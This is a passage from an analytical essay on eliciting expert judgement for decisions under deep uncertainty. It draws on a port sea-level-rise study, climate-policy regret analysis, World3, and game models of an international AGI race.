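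The question also treats x as known. Hurrying would raise the chance of winning to only 60 percent if x were 0.4, but to 80 percent if x were 0.2. Organisers can ask about all three cases, but each added question brings them closer to eliciting a full distribution. Morgan's airport interview continues with questions of this kind, such as the probability that the drive takes more than 40 minutes. The main difference is that the race model determines which cut-offs are worth asking about.

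The biggest drawback is that the question comes close to asking for the model's conclusion. An expert who wants a particular policy can easily see which answer supports it. The model also contributes less, because the experts are now predicting whether a government would race. It can still show what follows from their predictions. If both governments would reject the gamble, they could hold back together, but they might also both accelerate out of mistrust.

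### A port and a rising sea

Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018) used the reversed order in *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* to examine whether the Port of Los Angeles should strengthen its facilities against extreme floods at the next upgrade. They first found the conditions in which the investment would pass a cost-benefit test, then used scientific evidence to judge whether those conditions were likely enough. They compared this with a full probabilistic analysis, and the two approaches led to similar recommendations.

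Expert ranges for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise have since changed. In 2013, Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall published an elicitation that used Cooke's performance weights, which helped to overcome scientists' suspicion of expert judgement, according to Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*. Its 95th percentile for the contribution by 2100 was 84 centimetres. In 2019, a new panel put the 95th percentile at 81 centimetres if the world warms by 2°C and 178 centimetres if it warms by 5°C. A planner who had treated 84 centimetres as the worst case would have had to start again, whereas one who knew the sea level at which the investment pays would only have had to reconsider the chance of reaching it. However, no published study appears to have followed the revised ranges through to the port's decision, so this advantage is untested.

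In other cases, the choice of approach greatly affects the recommendation. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models of the climate and the economy, found the best policy for each, and tested every policy in all 100. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, nearly 30 years before the policy that is best on average if all the models are equally likely. One reason is that emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon caused, on average, four times as much regret as emitting that much too little.

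The policy with the lowest average regret also reaches zero in 2050. Average regret and average welfare rank policies identically if both use the same units and weights, so the 30-year gap must come partly from how the study measured regret or which policies it compared, not just from caution about the worst case. The largest regrets came from models in which warming does lasting damage to economic growth, so the decision to include those models can matter as much as the choice of probabilities.

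### When the model itself is wrong

None of these methods can correct a model with the wrong structure. Lempert and colleagues give the example of World3, the computer model behind the 1972 study *The Limits to Growth*. It tended to predict economic collapse because it assumed exponential growth, fixed natural limits and delayed responses. Economists objected that it left out prices, which encourage people to use less of a scarce resource or find a substitute, and wider input ranges would not have fixed that omission.

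RAND's own work shows how much the structure can matter in a race. Abraham and colleagues also analyse a version with many rounds, in which both countries hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. If the pace makes no difference to the countries' income before AGI arrives, their formula implies that caution can last when

c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B),

where p is the probability that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round. With x = 0.3, the threshold for the damage falls from 20 percent of the premium to 10 percent if p is 0.5, and to 2 percent if p is 0.9. Experts who correctly put the damage at 12 percent would be describing a prisoner's dilemma in the one-shot game, but a race that two watchful countries could avoid in the repeated game if p were 0.5. Asking them whether the damage is above 20 percent would be asking about the wrong threshold.

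Other changes would make the threshold meaningless. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the country in second place might do better by learning from the leader. The premium would then be negative, and a country would have no reason to hurry. Root models a game in which the countries' main choice is whether to sabotage each other, so the question about hurrying would miss that choice.

Organisers can also ask experts about the model's structure. Morgan describes a study in which health experts judged the relative likelihood of several biological models of how formaldehyde might cause cancer. A panel on AI races could do the same for the one-shot game, the repeated game and the sabotage game. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, likewise recommends using several models instead of one. The experts could only compare games that someone had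 already thought of, so organisers should also ask how likely it is that none of them fits.
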